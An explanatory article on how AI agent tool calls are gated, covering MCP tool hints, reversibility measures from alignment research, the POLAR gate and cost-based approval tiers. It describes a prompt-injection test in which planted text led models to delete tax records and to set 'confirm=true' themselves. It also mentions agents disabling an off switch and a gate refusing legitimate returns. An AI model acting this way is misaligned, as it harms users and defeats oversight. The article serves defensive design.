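| Overwriting a scratch file | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paying $1,000, with an hour to recall it | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Paying $1,000 with no recall | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
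| Restarting the shared server | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Emailing 3,000 customers' records | No | No | No | Yes |

A payment could be classed as destructive or not, because it adds a transaction to a ledger but takes money out of an account. So could a restart, which deletes no stored files but can destroy unsaved work. Emailing the customer records is the worst of the five actions, but it is the only one that is clearly not destructive, because it only adds a message. A client that warned only about destructive tools would therefore warn the user before deleting the scratch file but not before emailing the customer records.

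Combining hints fixes this. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced how 41 open-source clients and toolkits for building agents handle tool calls by default. The command-line version of OpenAI's Codex asks the user unless a tool is not destructive and is either read-only or not open-world. It would ask about the email, because that tool reaches outsiders, and about the scratch file and both payments. Whether it asked about the restart would depend on how the developer answered the unclear question.

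The two payments still look identical. The hints are also set for each tool rather than each call, so they don't reflect the amount of a payment, how many people receive an email or the 40 colleagues who share the server.

A fifth flag for reversibility would distinguish moving a file to the bin from erasing it. It would work less well for the payment that the user can recall for an hour, because the correct value would change from "yes" to "no" when the hour ended. A field giving the length of the recall window would solve that, but it would hold a quantity rather than a yes/no value.

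### What would a client do differently?

In *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) propose five questions for anyone who wants to add a hint. The first is what client behaviour the hint would enable. If no concrete action would change, they write, the hint probably doesn't belong in the protocol. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer of the protocol, had raised the same objection to an early draft of a wider set of hints: "It's not clear to me exactly how a client would behave differently".

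The post's next questions are whether the hint is useful when the server might be lying, whether a private field would be enough, and whether the hint helps a client reason about tools in combination. The last question is whether the hint's value depends on it being true. If it does, its proposer wants a guarantee, which has to come from elsewhere in the system.

The first question keeps the vocabulary small. This matters because every server developer has to work out the right answer for every tool even if no client uses the hint, and a wrong answer may mislead a later client that does.

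According to Hungerford and colleagues, companies that adopt the protocol want more hints than it has, while developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach. A company that runs both the servers and the clients can pass the test more easily, because it can decide what its clients will do with a "customer data" label. The post suggests that such companies put their labels in a custom metadata field, which the protocol already allows, and propose a standard hint once they have evidence from real use. But off-the-shelf clients won't recognise the field, so the label would have no effect in an agent bought from someone else.

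Some information that the four hints miss would pass the test. For example, a client that knew how long a payment could be recalled could send it at once and show an undo button until time ran out. A client that knew the number of recipients could ask for approval only for large mailings.

The existing hints also pass, but they have little effect in practice. Of the 41 clients and toolkits that Yao and colleagues examined, 32 had no approval step by default and seven prompted before ordinary calls. The destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of the 41. The read-only hint has slightly more effect, because VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, skips its prompt for tools marked read-only.

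### Danger that comes from a combination

The advantage of separate flags is clearest when no single action is severe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or email. Researchers have demonstrated the attack with a malicious calendar event, a server that reads the calendar, and a tool that runs code on the user's computer.

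Suppose that an agent can read web pages, search the user's mailbox and send email. With a severity tier for each tool, the designer has to choose between asking about every outgoing email and asking about none. A gate that keeps flags for the whole session can be more selective:

1. The agent reads a web page, and the gate turns on the "untrusted content" flag.
2. The agent searches the mailbox, and the gate turns on the "private data" flag.
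3. The agent tries to send an email. Both flags are on, so the gate asks the user.

If the agent had sent the email before reading the page, the gate would have allowed it. The email tool is the same in both cases, so a rating of that tool alone could not produce different decisions.

The method can also prompt the user too often. Anyone can send the user an email, so searching a mailbox can turn on both flags. An email assistant would then need approval for nearly every message it sent. The rule is also designed to prevent theft, so it can miss accidental leaks. If the agent in the test case chose the wrong address by mistake, without having read anything untrusted, the customer records would still go out.

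Flags can't capture every dangerous combination either. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a €1,500 travel budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking fits the budget, but together they exceed it. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a nonrefundable flight. To prevent this, a gate has to add up the prices.

### Proposals for more hints

The protocol's four hints can't express the trifecta because none marks private data and the open-world hint doesn't distinguish a tool that reads web pages from one that sends email. Several open proposals are intended to fill this gap.

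Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* put four drafts on an interest group's agenda in April 2026. One, from GitHub and OpenAI staff, would add labels for trust and sensitivity. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft, a participant in the group, submitted a trial library for this draft in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, under the username kapil8811. The library lets a server declare how sensitive its data is, where data comes from and goes, and how severe an outcome could be. Even the flag-based approach may therefore end up including a severity rating.

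Another draft, Tool Resolution, would let a client send the server a planned call's arguments and get back the hints for that call. A file tool that can both read and delete could then count as read-only when it reads. The other two drafts cover a more comprehensive set of hints and the choice of model for a tool.

The interest group can only make recommendations. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal doesn't enter the formal process until a working group or the core maintainers agree to sponsor it. By late November, none of the accepted and final proposals in the protocol's index added a tool hint. The charter still lists "a few well-defined hints vs. a richer, extensible vocabulary" as an open question.

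### Hints and enforcement

A dishonest developer can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a hint that it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all hints from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every flag a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The schema still includes a warning that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

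Hints from an untrusted server add almost nothing to the cautious defaults. A client already assumes that an unlabelled tool is destructive and open-world, so it learns nothing from a hint that agrees and has no reason to believe one that disagrees. Only a trusted server's hints can safely reduce the number of prompts. Hungerford and colleagues report that most clients distinguish only between trusted and untrusted servers, and treat installing a server as a sign of trust.

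Even an accurate hint doesn't block an action by itself. Yao and colleagues built a server with a tool for deleting notes, correctly labelled as destructive, and connected it to four toolkits. A user asked the agent to delete an old draft, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete some tax records as well. Some models followed the planted instruction much more often than others, but all 180 attempts to delete the tax records succeeded.

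In a second version, the tool ran only if the call included the setting "confirm=true". Models supplied the setting themselves in 127 of 169 attempts, even though the planted text hadn't mentioned it. A confirmation doesn't act as a check on the model if the model can give it on the user's behalf. Hungerford and colleagues recommend sandboxes or network controls for anyone who needs a guarantee.

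### Checking hints against other evidence

Defenders of hints reply that a hint doesn't have to be perfectly reliable if a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call, compares it with other signals. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, for example, can require a minimum trust score for a server, and it keeps a fingerprint of each tool's description and input format. The fingerprint lets it detect changes made after someone has approved the tool, but not a description that was false from the start.

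Finding a false label means examining what the tool does. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a program that reads a server's code and also runs the server in a sandbox. In a test on nine vulnerable servers, the sandbox runs detected all nine, while reading the code missed the seven written in JavaScript. Because all nine were vulnerable, the test doesn't show how often the program raises false alarms on safe servers. Other scanners raise false alarms often. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that when people checked a sample of the alerts in *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026), they confirmed fewer than half.

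Many tools have no hints to check. Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the protocol's official registry, and 195 started. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints. Almost every server labelled either all of its tools (72 servers) or none (122). *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints on only 325 of 1,856 tools. Even the protocol's own example server had hints on just one of its 18 tools until May, when the maintainers merged olaservo's *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (2026).

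Coverage was higher in Trofimov and Novikov's count of 98,291 tools on remote servers, where 74% had at least one hint. This was partly because a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled all of its own. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%. The destructive hint also doesn't apply to read-only tools, and only 12.9% of all the tools had a meaningful destructive label.

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if clients acted on the hints anyway. They paired a sample of destructive tools with each of 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application asked the user unless a tool's label said it was read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. In the remaining pairs, the tool is wrongly labelled safe and has no confirmation step of its own. Including tools that the original search missed raises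 the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients and toolkits.

Some of those labels may be correct. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but a developer following the protocol's definition could honestly say that it only adds something.

Under this rule, a tool labelled destructive gets the same prompt as one with no label, so the improvement comes from the cautious default, and the hints matter only where they remove a prompt. For tools that had looked destructive but turned out not to be, the user would still be prompted in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. The hints would therefore remove about one prompt in six for this group, but 5.4% of the destructive pairs would run without approval. The hints would probably remove a larger share of prompts for ordinary search and reading tools, which developers can label read-only with little doubt.

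## Measures of reversibility in alignment research

Many schemes for sorting agents' actions use reversibility as a criterion, but designers applying it have to decide what counts as undoing an action. Researchers in planning and AI alignment have proposed several definitions. They first asked whether an agent could undo an action, and later tried to measure how much an action reduces the options available afterward.

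### Returning to the earlier state

Planning is the branch of AI concerned with finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Its simplest models describe the world as a list of facts, and each action adds some facts and deletes others. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible when other actions can return the world to its original state. A stricter version requires one fixed sequence that works wherever the action is possible. If *a*(*s*) is the state after action *a* in state *s*, and π is the sequence that undoes it, then

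π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*, for every state *s* in the set *S* where *a* is possible

The designer chooses *S*, and whether an action counts as reversible can depend on that choice. Suppose an agent can switch a setting on at any time, but can switch it off only when it is on. Switching it off is reversible, because switching it on again always restores the earlier state, but switching it on is not reversible over all states. If the setting was already on, switching it off afterward does not restore the earlier state. For example, an agent that shares a folder with a colleague who already had access could remove that access when it later undoes the share. If *S* contains only states in which the setting is off, switching it on is reversible, so in practice the agent should check the setting first.

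Checking for an undo sequence can be slow. The version of this problem that covers all states is NP-complete even when the sequence's length is limited, so no known method is fast in every case.

This definition classifies an action only as reversible or irreversible, without measuring how much effort or money it would take to undo. It also requires a return to the exact earlier state, so the PocketOS deletion counts as irreversible if the list of facts includes the outage.

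### Counting what an action closes off

Alignment researchers came to reversibility through the problem of side effects. A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way, because nobody mentioned the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a robot to walk around the vase but still break eggs when asked for an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the robot's reward instead:

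total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The designer sets β according to how much side effects matter. The deviation depends on reachability, *R*(*x*; *y*), which is 1 if the agent is already in state *y*, 0 if it can never get there from *x*, and γ^*N* if the best route takes *N* steps. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, so an action that takes ten steps to undo counts as slightly worse than one that can be undone in a single step.

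The simplest penalty is 1 − *R*(current state; baseline state). It reaches its maximum of 1 for any irreversible action, whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred, much as the EU's Rule 11 puts every irreversible deterioration in health in the same class as death. Relative reachability looks at all the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline, and averages the losses:

deviation = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

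Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each one, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward that the agent could still collect by pursuing goal *i* after action *a*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing:

penalty = sum over all goals of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

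total reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ (sum of *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅))

A small grid shows how the measures differ. A robot can move freely among four squares, and two vases stand beside the grid. The robot can break either vase, or both at once, but can't repair them. With four positions and two conditions for each vase, there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states, and at the start the robot can reach them all. It can still reach eight after breaking one vase and four after breaking both.

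For the second method, suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 at the start: standing in one corner, polishing the first vase and polishing the second. Breaking a vase reduces one of them to zero. With γ at 1 for the two reachability measures, the results are:

| What the robot does | Simple unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility (penalty ÷ total) |
|---|---|---|---|
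| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks one vase | 1 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| Breaks both vases | 1 | 12/16 = 0.75 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

Relative reachability penalizes breaking two vases more than breaking one, but the penalty levels off as more are broken. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty is 0.5 for one vase and just under 1 for a hundred. The attainable-utility penalty rises in proportion to the number of broken vases, provided that there is a separate goal for each vase.

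Neither formula includes the value of what the robot destroys, so someone has to supply it. If a model describes a scratch file and a live database with one fact each, losing either one halves the number of reachable states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. With attainable utility, the designer can instead add more goals that depend on the database.

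Relative reachability counts only losses as impact, while attainable utility also counts gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that expects people to shut it down can improve its prospects for almost any goal by disabling its off switch, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

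### The choice of baseline

Both methods compare the agent's action with some alternative, and a poor choice of alternative can cause new problems.

| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | It may stop changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It may undo its own good work |
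| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped its latest action | It can miss delayed effects |

In one test, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the plate away. In another, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and an agent using this baseline can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to remove the penalty.

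The stepwise baseline, introduced by Turner and colleagues, avoids both problems by penalizing the agent only once for each action, but it can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline is a world in which the vase was already on the belt. The agent is therefore never penalized for the breakage. Projecting the results of acting and of doing nothing further into the future, and comparing those, corrects this.

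The experiments mostly confirmed this. In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalized with relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi away with the starting-state baseline, and passed all three main tests with the stepwise one. Agents penalized with simple unreachability failed a test with a movable box under every baseline, because the penalty was the same for pushing the box into a corner as for pushing it aside. The researchers tuned β separately for each test, using a safety score that the agent never received. The results therefore show that a good setting exists, but not how to find it in advance, which is harder.

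Turner and colleagues ran five grid tests, and their full method passed them all. An agent using relative reachability failed two, disabling the off switch in one and putting the rescued vase back in the other. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of baseline and to counting gains as well as losses, and they expect relative reachability to pass with the same choices. Their auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. Goals unrelated to vases can still depend on the agent not getting stuck or destroying things. However, the agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its small world, and a version without one failed the off-switch test.

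Comparing an action with doing nothing also assumes that doing nothing is safe. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so spilling coffee in the car counts as harmless by comparison. An agent halfway through moving a database could face a similar problem if stopping would leave the data unusable.

Exact relative reachability is practical only in tiny worlds, because it compares every pair of states. According to *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), Krakovna's group later began rewarding agents for staying able to complete possible future tasks, and Turner's group got good results with a single auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated environment. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents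 by replacing the *Q* values with scores from any set of overseers.

### Learning which state comes first

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate reversibility without a model of the world, by training a program on the simpler task of predicting which of two states from a recording came first.

Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, uses a glass and a rubber ball to explain how the order of events can indicate whether a change is reversible. A glass that falls and breaks is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor. A ball bounces back up, so across many pairs of moments, its higher and lower positions are about equally likely to come first. If the order never varies, the change is probably irreversible.

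Formally, an action's degree of reversibility is the highest probability, over all ways of acting afterwards, that the agent returns to the earlier state. Without chance events, this is always 0 or 1. It is usually hard to calculate, so the researchers estimate how often the earlier state comes after the later one in recordings that contain both. They proved that

estimated reversibility ≥ ½ × probability that the agent returns

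where the probability assumes that the agent keeps acting as it did in the recordings. An estimate of 0.1 therefore means at most a 20% chance of getting back. Training needs no human labels, because the recording itself contains the right order.

The reversibility estimate can be used as a penalty or as a gate. In the penalty version, the agent loses some reward for an action that seems hard to reverse, but it may still take the action. In the gate version, a filter rejects any action whose estimate is below a threshold, and the agent has to choose again.

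With the gate's threshold set to 0.4, an agent that chose its moves at random kept a pole balanced on a moving cart for the full 50,000 steps, while two standard trained agents managed at most 1,152 and 2,801. In a second test, an agent had to cross a field without trampling the grass. With a threshold of 0.2, it spoiled no grass during training but learned more slowly. A threshold that works for one task may therefore not suit another.

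In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, Ferret estimates that only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but that about half of the levels can't be solved without one. An agent penalized for irreversible actions solved virtually all of the 1,000 test levels, whereas a gate that blocked every irreversible action would have made about half of them impossible. Some pushes take 17 moves to undo, and a binary label would not distinguish them from pushes that are easier to undo.

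The main weakness is that the order of events can reflect habit rather than irreversibility. An office may always move invoices from "draft" to "approved", although anyone could change them back. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents whose behaviour varies and changes as they learn. The method also needs experience of the actions in question. A simulated pole can fall thousands of times without harm, but deleting live databases to collect examples would do real damage.

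Later work has used learned reversibility in other ways. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains its own classifier to decide when a learning agent should ask a person to reset its surroundings. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines the order-based estimate with rolling back to an earlier state.

### Whose options an action removes

All of these measures concern what the agent itself can still do. Suppose an agent takes the only key to a workshop. It can still go anywhere and bring the key back later, so it has lost almost none of its own options, but anyone else who needs the workshop is locked out.

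Alamdari and colleagues therefore add other people's prospects to the agent's reward. In simplified form,

total reward = α₁ × agent's own reward + α₂ × reward that others can expect

The parameters α₁ and α₂ are called "caring coefficients". The agent needs some estimate of what the others might want to do, but it doesn't have to know exactly who they are.

In one experiment, two simulated agents each had to build a box in a workshop with a single key. Each step cost a point, and the second agent lost far more if it never got the key. With α₁ at 1, the first agent's behaviour depended on α₂:

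| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so even a very small weight is enough. With a weight above 1, the total stays at −58, but the other agent does the waiting. These last two cases have the same total, although they differ for each agent.

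Protecting one person can also make things worse for another. In a second example, a path to the exit crosses someone's garden. An agent that gives the owner a weight of 1 walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, the agent builds a fence, and a third person then has to take the longer route too.

Reversibility alone can't show who bears a loss, because its formulas include states and the routes between them but not people. A $1,000 payment that nobody can recall gets the same score whether the money comes from the user's account or a colleague's. Whether a payment can be undone may also depend on who is trying to undo it. The recipient of a mistaken payment can send the money back, while the user who made it may be unable to reverse it.

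The method has its own difficulties. People's rewards may be on very different scales, and Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to obtain realistic estimates of what others value. In some versions, the agent can avoid a penalty by never finishing its task. A follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), illustrates the aim with a robot cook that cleans a shared kitchen and leaves some milk for the next student.

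### POLAR's five relations and one threshold

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the planning definition to language-model agents that call tools. A human curator first describes each tool using five relations. Before a call that changes something can run, a gate searches for a sequence of calls that would undo it. In the table, *w* is the curator's confidence in the description, which is above 0 and at most 1.

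| Relation | Meaning | Score for one step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool fully undoes the change | *w* | Renaming a file, then restoring its old name |
| Bounded reversibility | The change can be undone while a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the bags on a flight reservation |
| Compensation | Another call makes up for the change at some cost | *w* × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the fare difference |
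| Irreversible consumption | The call uses up something for good | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| External side effect | The call reaches someone outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

The gate then works in four steps:

1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls.
2. It goes through the proposed calls, latest first, and finds a way to undo each one.
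3. It scores the whole undo sequence by its weakest step.
4. It refuses the call if there is no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80.

Suppose an agent proposes to change a customer's bags (score 0.99) and flights (score 0.855). The sequence scores 0.855 and passes. If the agent also proposes to email a certificate, the sequence scores 0 and the gate blocks it.

The gate scores a sequence by its weakest step, so losses don't add up. Ten steps that each score 0.855 get the same result as one. The gate also calculates a cumulative loss, but uses it only to choose among undo sequences that have already passed.

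Across 979 approved sequences, the score took only four values: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. The threshold turned all four into approvals. Kang's team also built versions that ask the user or only keep a log, but their reliable results cover only the version that refuses.

The payment that can be recalled within an hour would score the same with 59 minutes left as with one second left, because the condition would hold for the whole hour. POLAR's loss values affect the score only for actions that someone can partly make up for. An action that nobody can undo scores 0 whatever the size of the loss, although size matters most for such actions. Overwriting the scratch file and emailing the customer records would therefore both score 0.

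### What POLAR changed

The researchers tested the gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with six models in three domains. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain, both with and without the gate. Mean task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations.

| Domain | Models that improved | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.119 | +0.182 |
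| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.242 | +0.029 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.060 | +0.053 |

The two strongest models improved in only one of their six combinations, while the four weaker ones improved in seven of twelve. Some of the changes are too small to be sure of. When Kang and colleagues compared matching runs of the same tasks, four gains and four losses were clearly different from zero.

In retail, a gate that relied on reversibility blocked returns and exchanges more often than any other calls, because the curator had described them as external side effects. But the customer may want these actions, and a store's agent that refuses to process returns is not very useful. The gate also needs to know whether an action is authorized, which a reversibility score doesn't include.

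Another test raises doubts about the airline gains. For one of the weaker models, the researchers removed every relation except exact inverses. The airline tools have no exact inverses, so the gate refused almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same set of tests. The search for an undo sequence may have added nothing on the airline tasks. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may score better simply because the gate blocks most of its changes.

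Reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. The gate blocked 1,745 calls across the tests, and nobody independently labelled them as harmful or harmless, so its false positive and false negative rates are unknown. The gate also doesn't test the undo sequence. If the curator leaves out that a tool also sends an email, the gate may approve a call because it found a way to undo the rest.

Still, a refusal from POLAR comes with a reason a person can check, such as "no undo sequence found" or "external side effect". A curator can correct a wrong entry for a tool much more easily than a wrong judgement inside a language model.

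### Four ways to roll back

Being able to undo an action also matters when the agent has done nothing wrong but the user changes their mind. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions by what it takes to roll them back then.

| Class | What rolling back requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Reading a file, querying a database |
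| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | A further action that makes the result acceptable | Cancelling a ticket for a fee, correcting an email |
| Irreversible | Nothing works, or the cost is prohibitive | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

The first label, "idempotent", is confusing. In the Model Context Protocol, it means that repeating an action has no further effect, which is true of deleting a database. Zhai and colleagues' formula has the same meaning, but their description and examples cover only actions that change nothing. A gate that used the formula to choose which actions to run freely would allow the deletion.

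The scheme also differs from POLAR on email. Zhai's team classifies a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, while POLAR scores emailing a certificate at 0. Both can be right, so the class has to depend on what the email contains. A correction is enough if an invitation had the wrong time, but not if the email gave a stranger 3,000 customers' records.

Zhai and colleagues also define a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with eight tools, two of them compensable or irreversible, has a ratio of 0.75. They argue that a lower ratio makes it harder for a user to change a request partway through. But the ratio counts tools rather than uses, so it is the same whether the agent sends one email or fifty. It also doesn't distinguish compensable actions, such as booking a cancellable ticket, from irreversible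 ones, such as settling a payment.

The four classes are more useful in the team's rollback method, which responds differently to each class that changes the world. When the user changes a request, the agent finds its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It keeps everything before that action. From that action on, it undoes reversible actions exactly, compensates for compensable ones, and uses a fallback for irreversible ones.

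On simulated planning, travel and publishing tasks, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as undoing everything and starting again (3.17). It threw away an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.4 for a full restart. Agents that ignored the new request scored 1.99. The researchers had labelled the tools' classes in advance, and didn't compare four classes with a split between reversible and irreversible actions.

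They argue more broadly that a better model can't make an action easier to undo once it has happened. Either the tools have to change, for example by offering a way to cancel, as Railway now does for agents' deletions, or the agent has to leave irreversible steps until last.

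## How many levels a decision can use

POLAR's gate treated all four of its approved scores the same way, so a single value would have worked as well. For the same reason, no gate can use more levels than it has different responses.

Suppose a gate rates actions from 1 to 10 and asks the user about anything rated 5 or 6. Merging those two levels wouldn't change how the gate treats any action. The designer can keep merging levels until each one has its own response. A gate with three responses therefore needs at most three levels, if every action is labeled correctly.

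Economists apply this argument to cases where one party sends signals to another. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) proves that if two signals lead the receiver to the same action, the sender can replace them with one. Each remaining signal then amounts to a recommendation, such as "run" or "ask". The FDA similarly defines its device classes by the controls a device needs, and in the Model Context Protocol, the test for a new hint is what a client would do differently with it.

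The argument can fail if the sender doesn't know how the receiver will react. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) gives an example with two possible actions and a sender who is unsure of the receiver's beliefs. The best two-valued recommendation guarantees the sender a payoff of 1/4, while a less direct signal guarantees 3/10. A developer who labels tools for unfamiliar organisations may be in a similar position.

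### The price of a missing level

The figures in this example are illustrative. An action is wrong 1% of the time, and a wrong action loses *L* dollars. Running it costs nothing extra. Asking the user costs $2 of their time and catches 60% of errors, while a second approver costs $30 and catches 95%. The expected costs are:

run: 0.01*L*

ask the user: 2 + 0.004*L*

use a second approver: 30 + 0.0005*L*

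Asking the user costs $2 and saves 0.006*L*, so it is worthwhile when *L* is above $333. Using the second approver instead costs another $28 and saves another 0.0035*L*, so it is worthwhile when *L* is above $8,000. These two thresholds divide *L* into three levels, for not asking, asking the user, and asking the second approver.

| Loss if wrong | Run | Ask the user | Second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
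| $10 | $0.10 | $2.04 | $30.01 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $6 | $30.50 |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $402 | $80 |

The table shows how much a missing level raises the expected cost. Without the top level, the gate would ask the user about a $100,000 action, at an expected cost of $402 instead of $80. Without the middle level, it would run a $1,000 action, at an expected cost of $10 instead of $6.

The total depends on how common each kind of action is. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 actions could lose $10, 90 could lose $1,000 and 10 could lose $100,000. If the gate picks the cheapest response for each value of its signal, the costs are:

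| Signal | What the gate does | Expected cost of 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Asks the user about everything | $6,396 |
| Flag above $333 | Runs 900, sends 100 to a second approver | $3,635 |
| Flag above $8,000 | Runs 990, sends 10 to a second approver | $1,790 |
| Three tiers | Runs 900, asks about 90, sends 10 to a second approver | $1,430 |
| Exact loss in dollars | The same as with three tiers | $1,430 |

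Here the third tier saves $360 compared with the better flag, but moving the flag from the wrong boundary to the right one saves $1,845. The third tier would save more in a workload with more moderately severe actions. The exact dollar figure adds no further savings in either case.

Doctors have used this kind of arithmetic for decades. According to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor should withhold treatment if the disease is unlikely enough, treat at once if it is likely enough, and order a test in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the test splits one threshold into two. Asking the user also splits one threshold into two. If "run" and "second approver" were the only options, the threshold would be $3,158.

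### When a level stops being useful

A response needs its own level only if it is the cheapest choice for some actions. If users catch 60% of errors, asking them is cheapest when the loss is between $333 and $8,000. If they catch only 13.6%, that range narrows to between about $1,471 and $3,440. If they catch less than about 6.3%, asking is never the cheapest choice, so the gate needs only two levels, even if a third response is available.

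The price of asking has the same effect. At the original 60%, asking is no longer the best choice once it costs more than about $19. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyzes a similar case, in which a robot can act on its own diagnosis of a fault or ask a person first. The person gives a correct answer 80% of the time, no useful answer 15% of the time and a wrong answer 5% of the time. If a question costs 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis is less than 82% likely to be right. The threshold falls to 59% at 3 units and 24% at 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

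Giving an agent another possible response can also create a level. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent can search for an answer before asking a person, whose attention is limited. In one example, it should ask immediately if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60. For the mistaken payment, an agent could compare the account number with the supplier's last invoice before asking the user. If that check takes little effort and catches many errors, it is worth adding as a level between running the payment and asking.

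### Equal losses, different responses

So far, only the size of the loss has varied, but the two $1,000 payments show why size alone isn't enough. Suppose the gate can also run a payment and report it to the user immediately. The report costs $0.20 and recovers an average of 90% of the loss if the bank allows a recall.

| Response | Payment with an hour to recall it | Payment with no recall |
|---|---|---|
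| Run | $10 | $10 |
| Run and report | $1.20 | $10.20 |
| Ask the user | $6 | $6 |
| Second approver | $30.50 | $30.50 |

The gate should run and report the first payment but ask before making the second. No scale of magnitude can separate them, however many levels it has, because their magnitudes are equal. A smaller payment can even need more caution than a larger one. The gate should run and report a $3,000 payment that can be recalled, but ask about a $400 payment that can't.

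*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that offer help unprompted. A fixed threshold on how likely the user is to need help may not give the best decision when other features of the action also vary.

A single score could measure the loss left after any recovery, so the gate would count the recallable payment as a $100 loss and let it run. That works if the gate always sends the report when a recall is possible, but then the gate is already using reversibility as a separate fact. The report also has to recover more than 42% of the loss to be better than asking, so it helps only if people read it.

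Who an action affects is harder to capture in a score. A user can decide to risk $1,000 of their own money, but they usually can't make that choice for a customer. Scoring a customer's $1,000 loss as if it were $2,000 might lead to more review, but the user might still be the reviewer.

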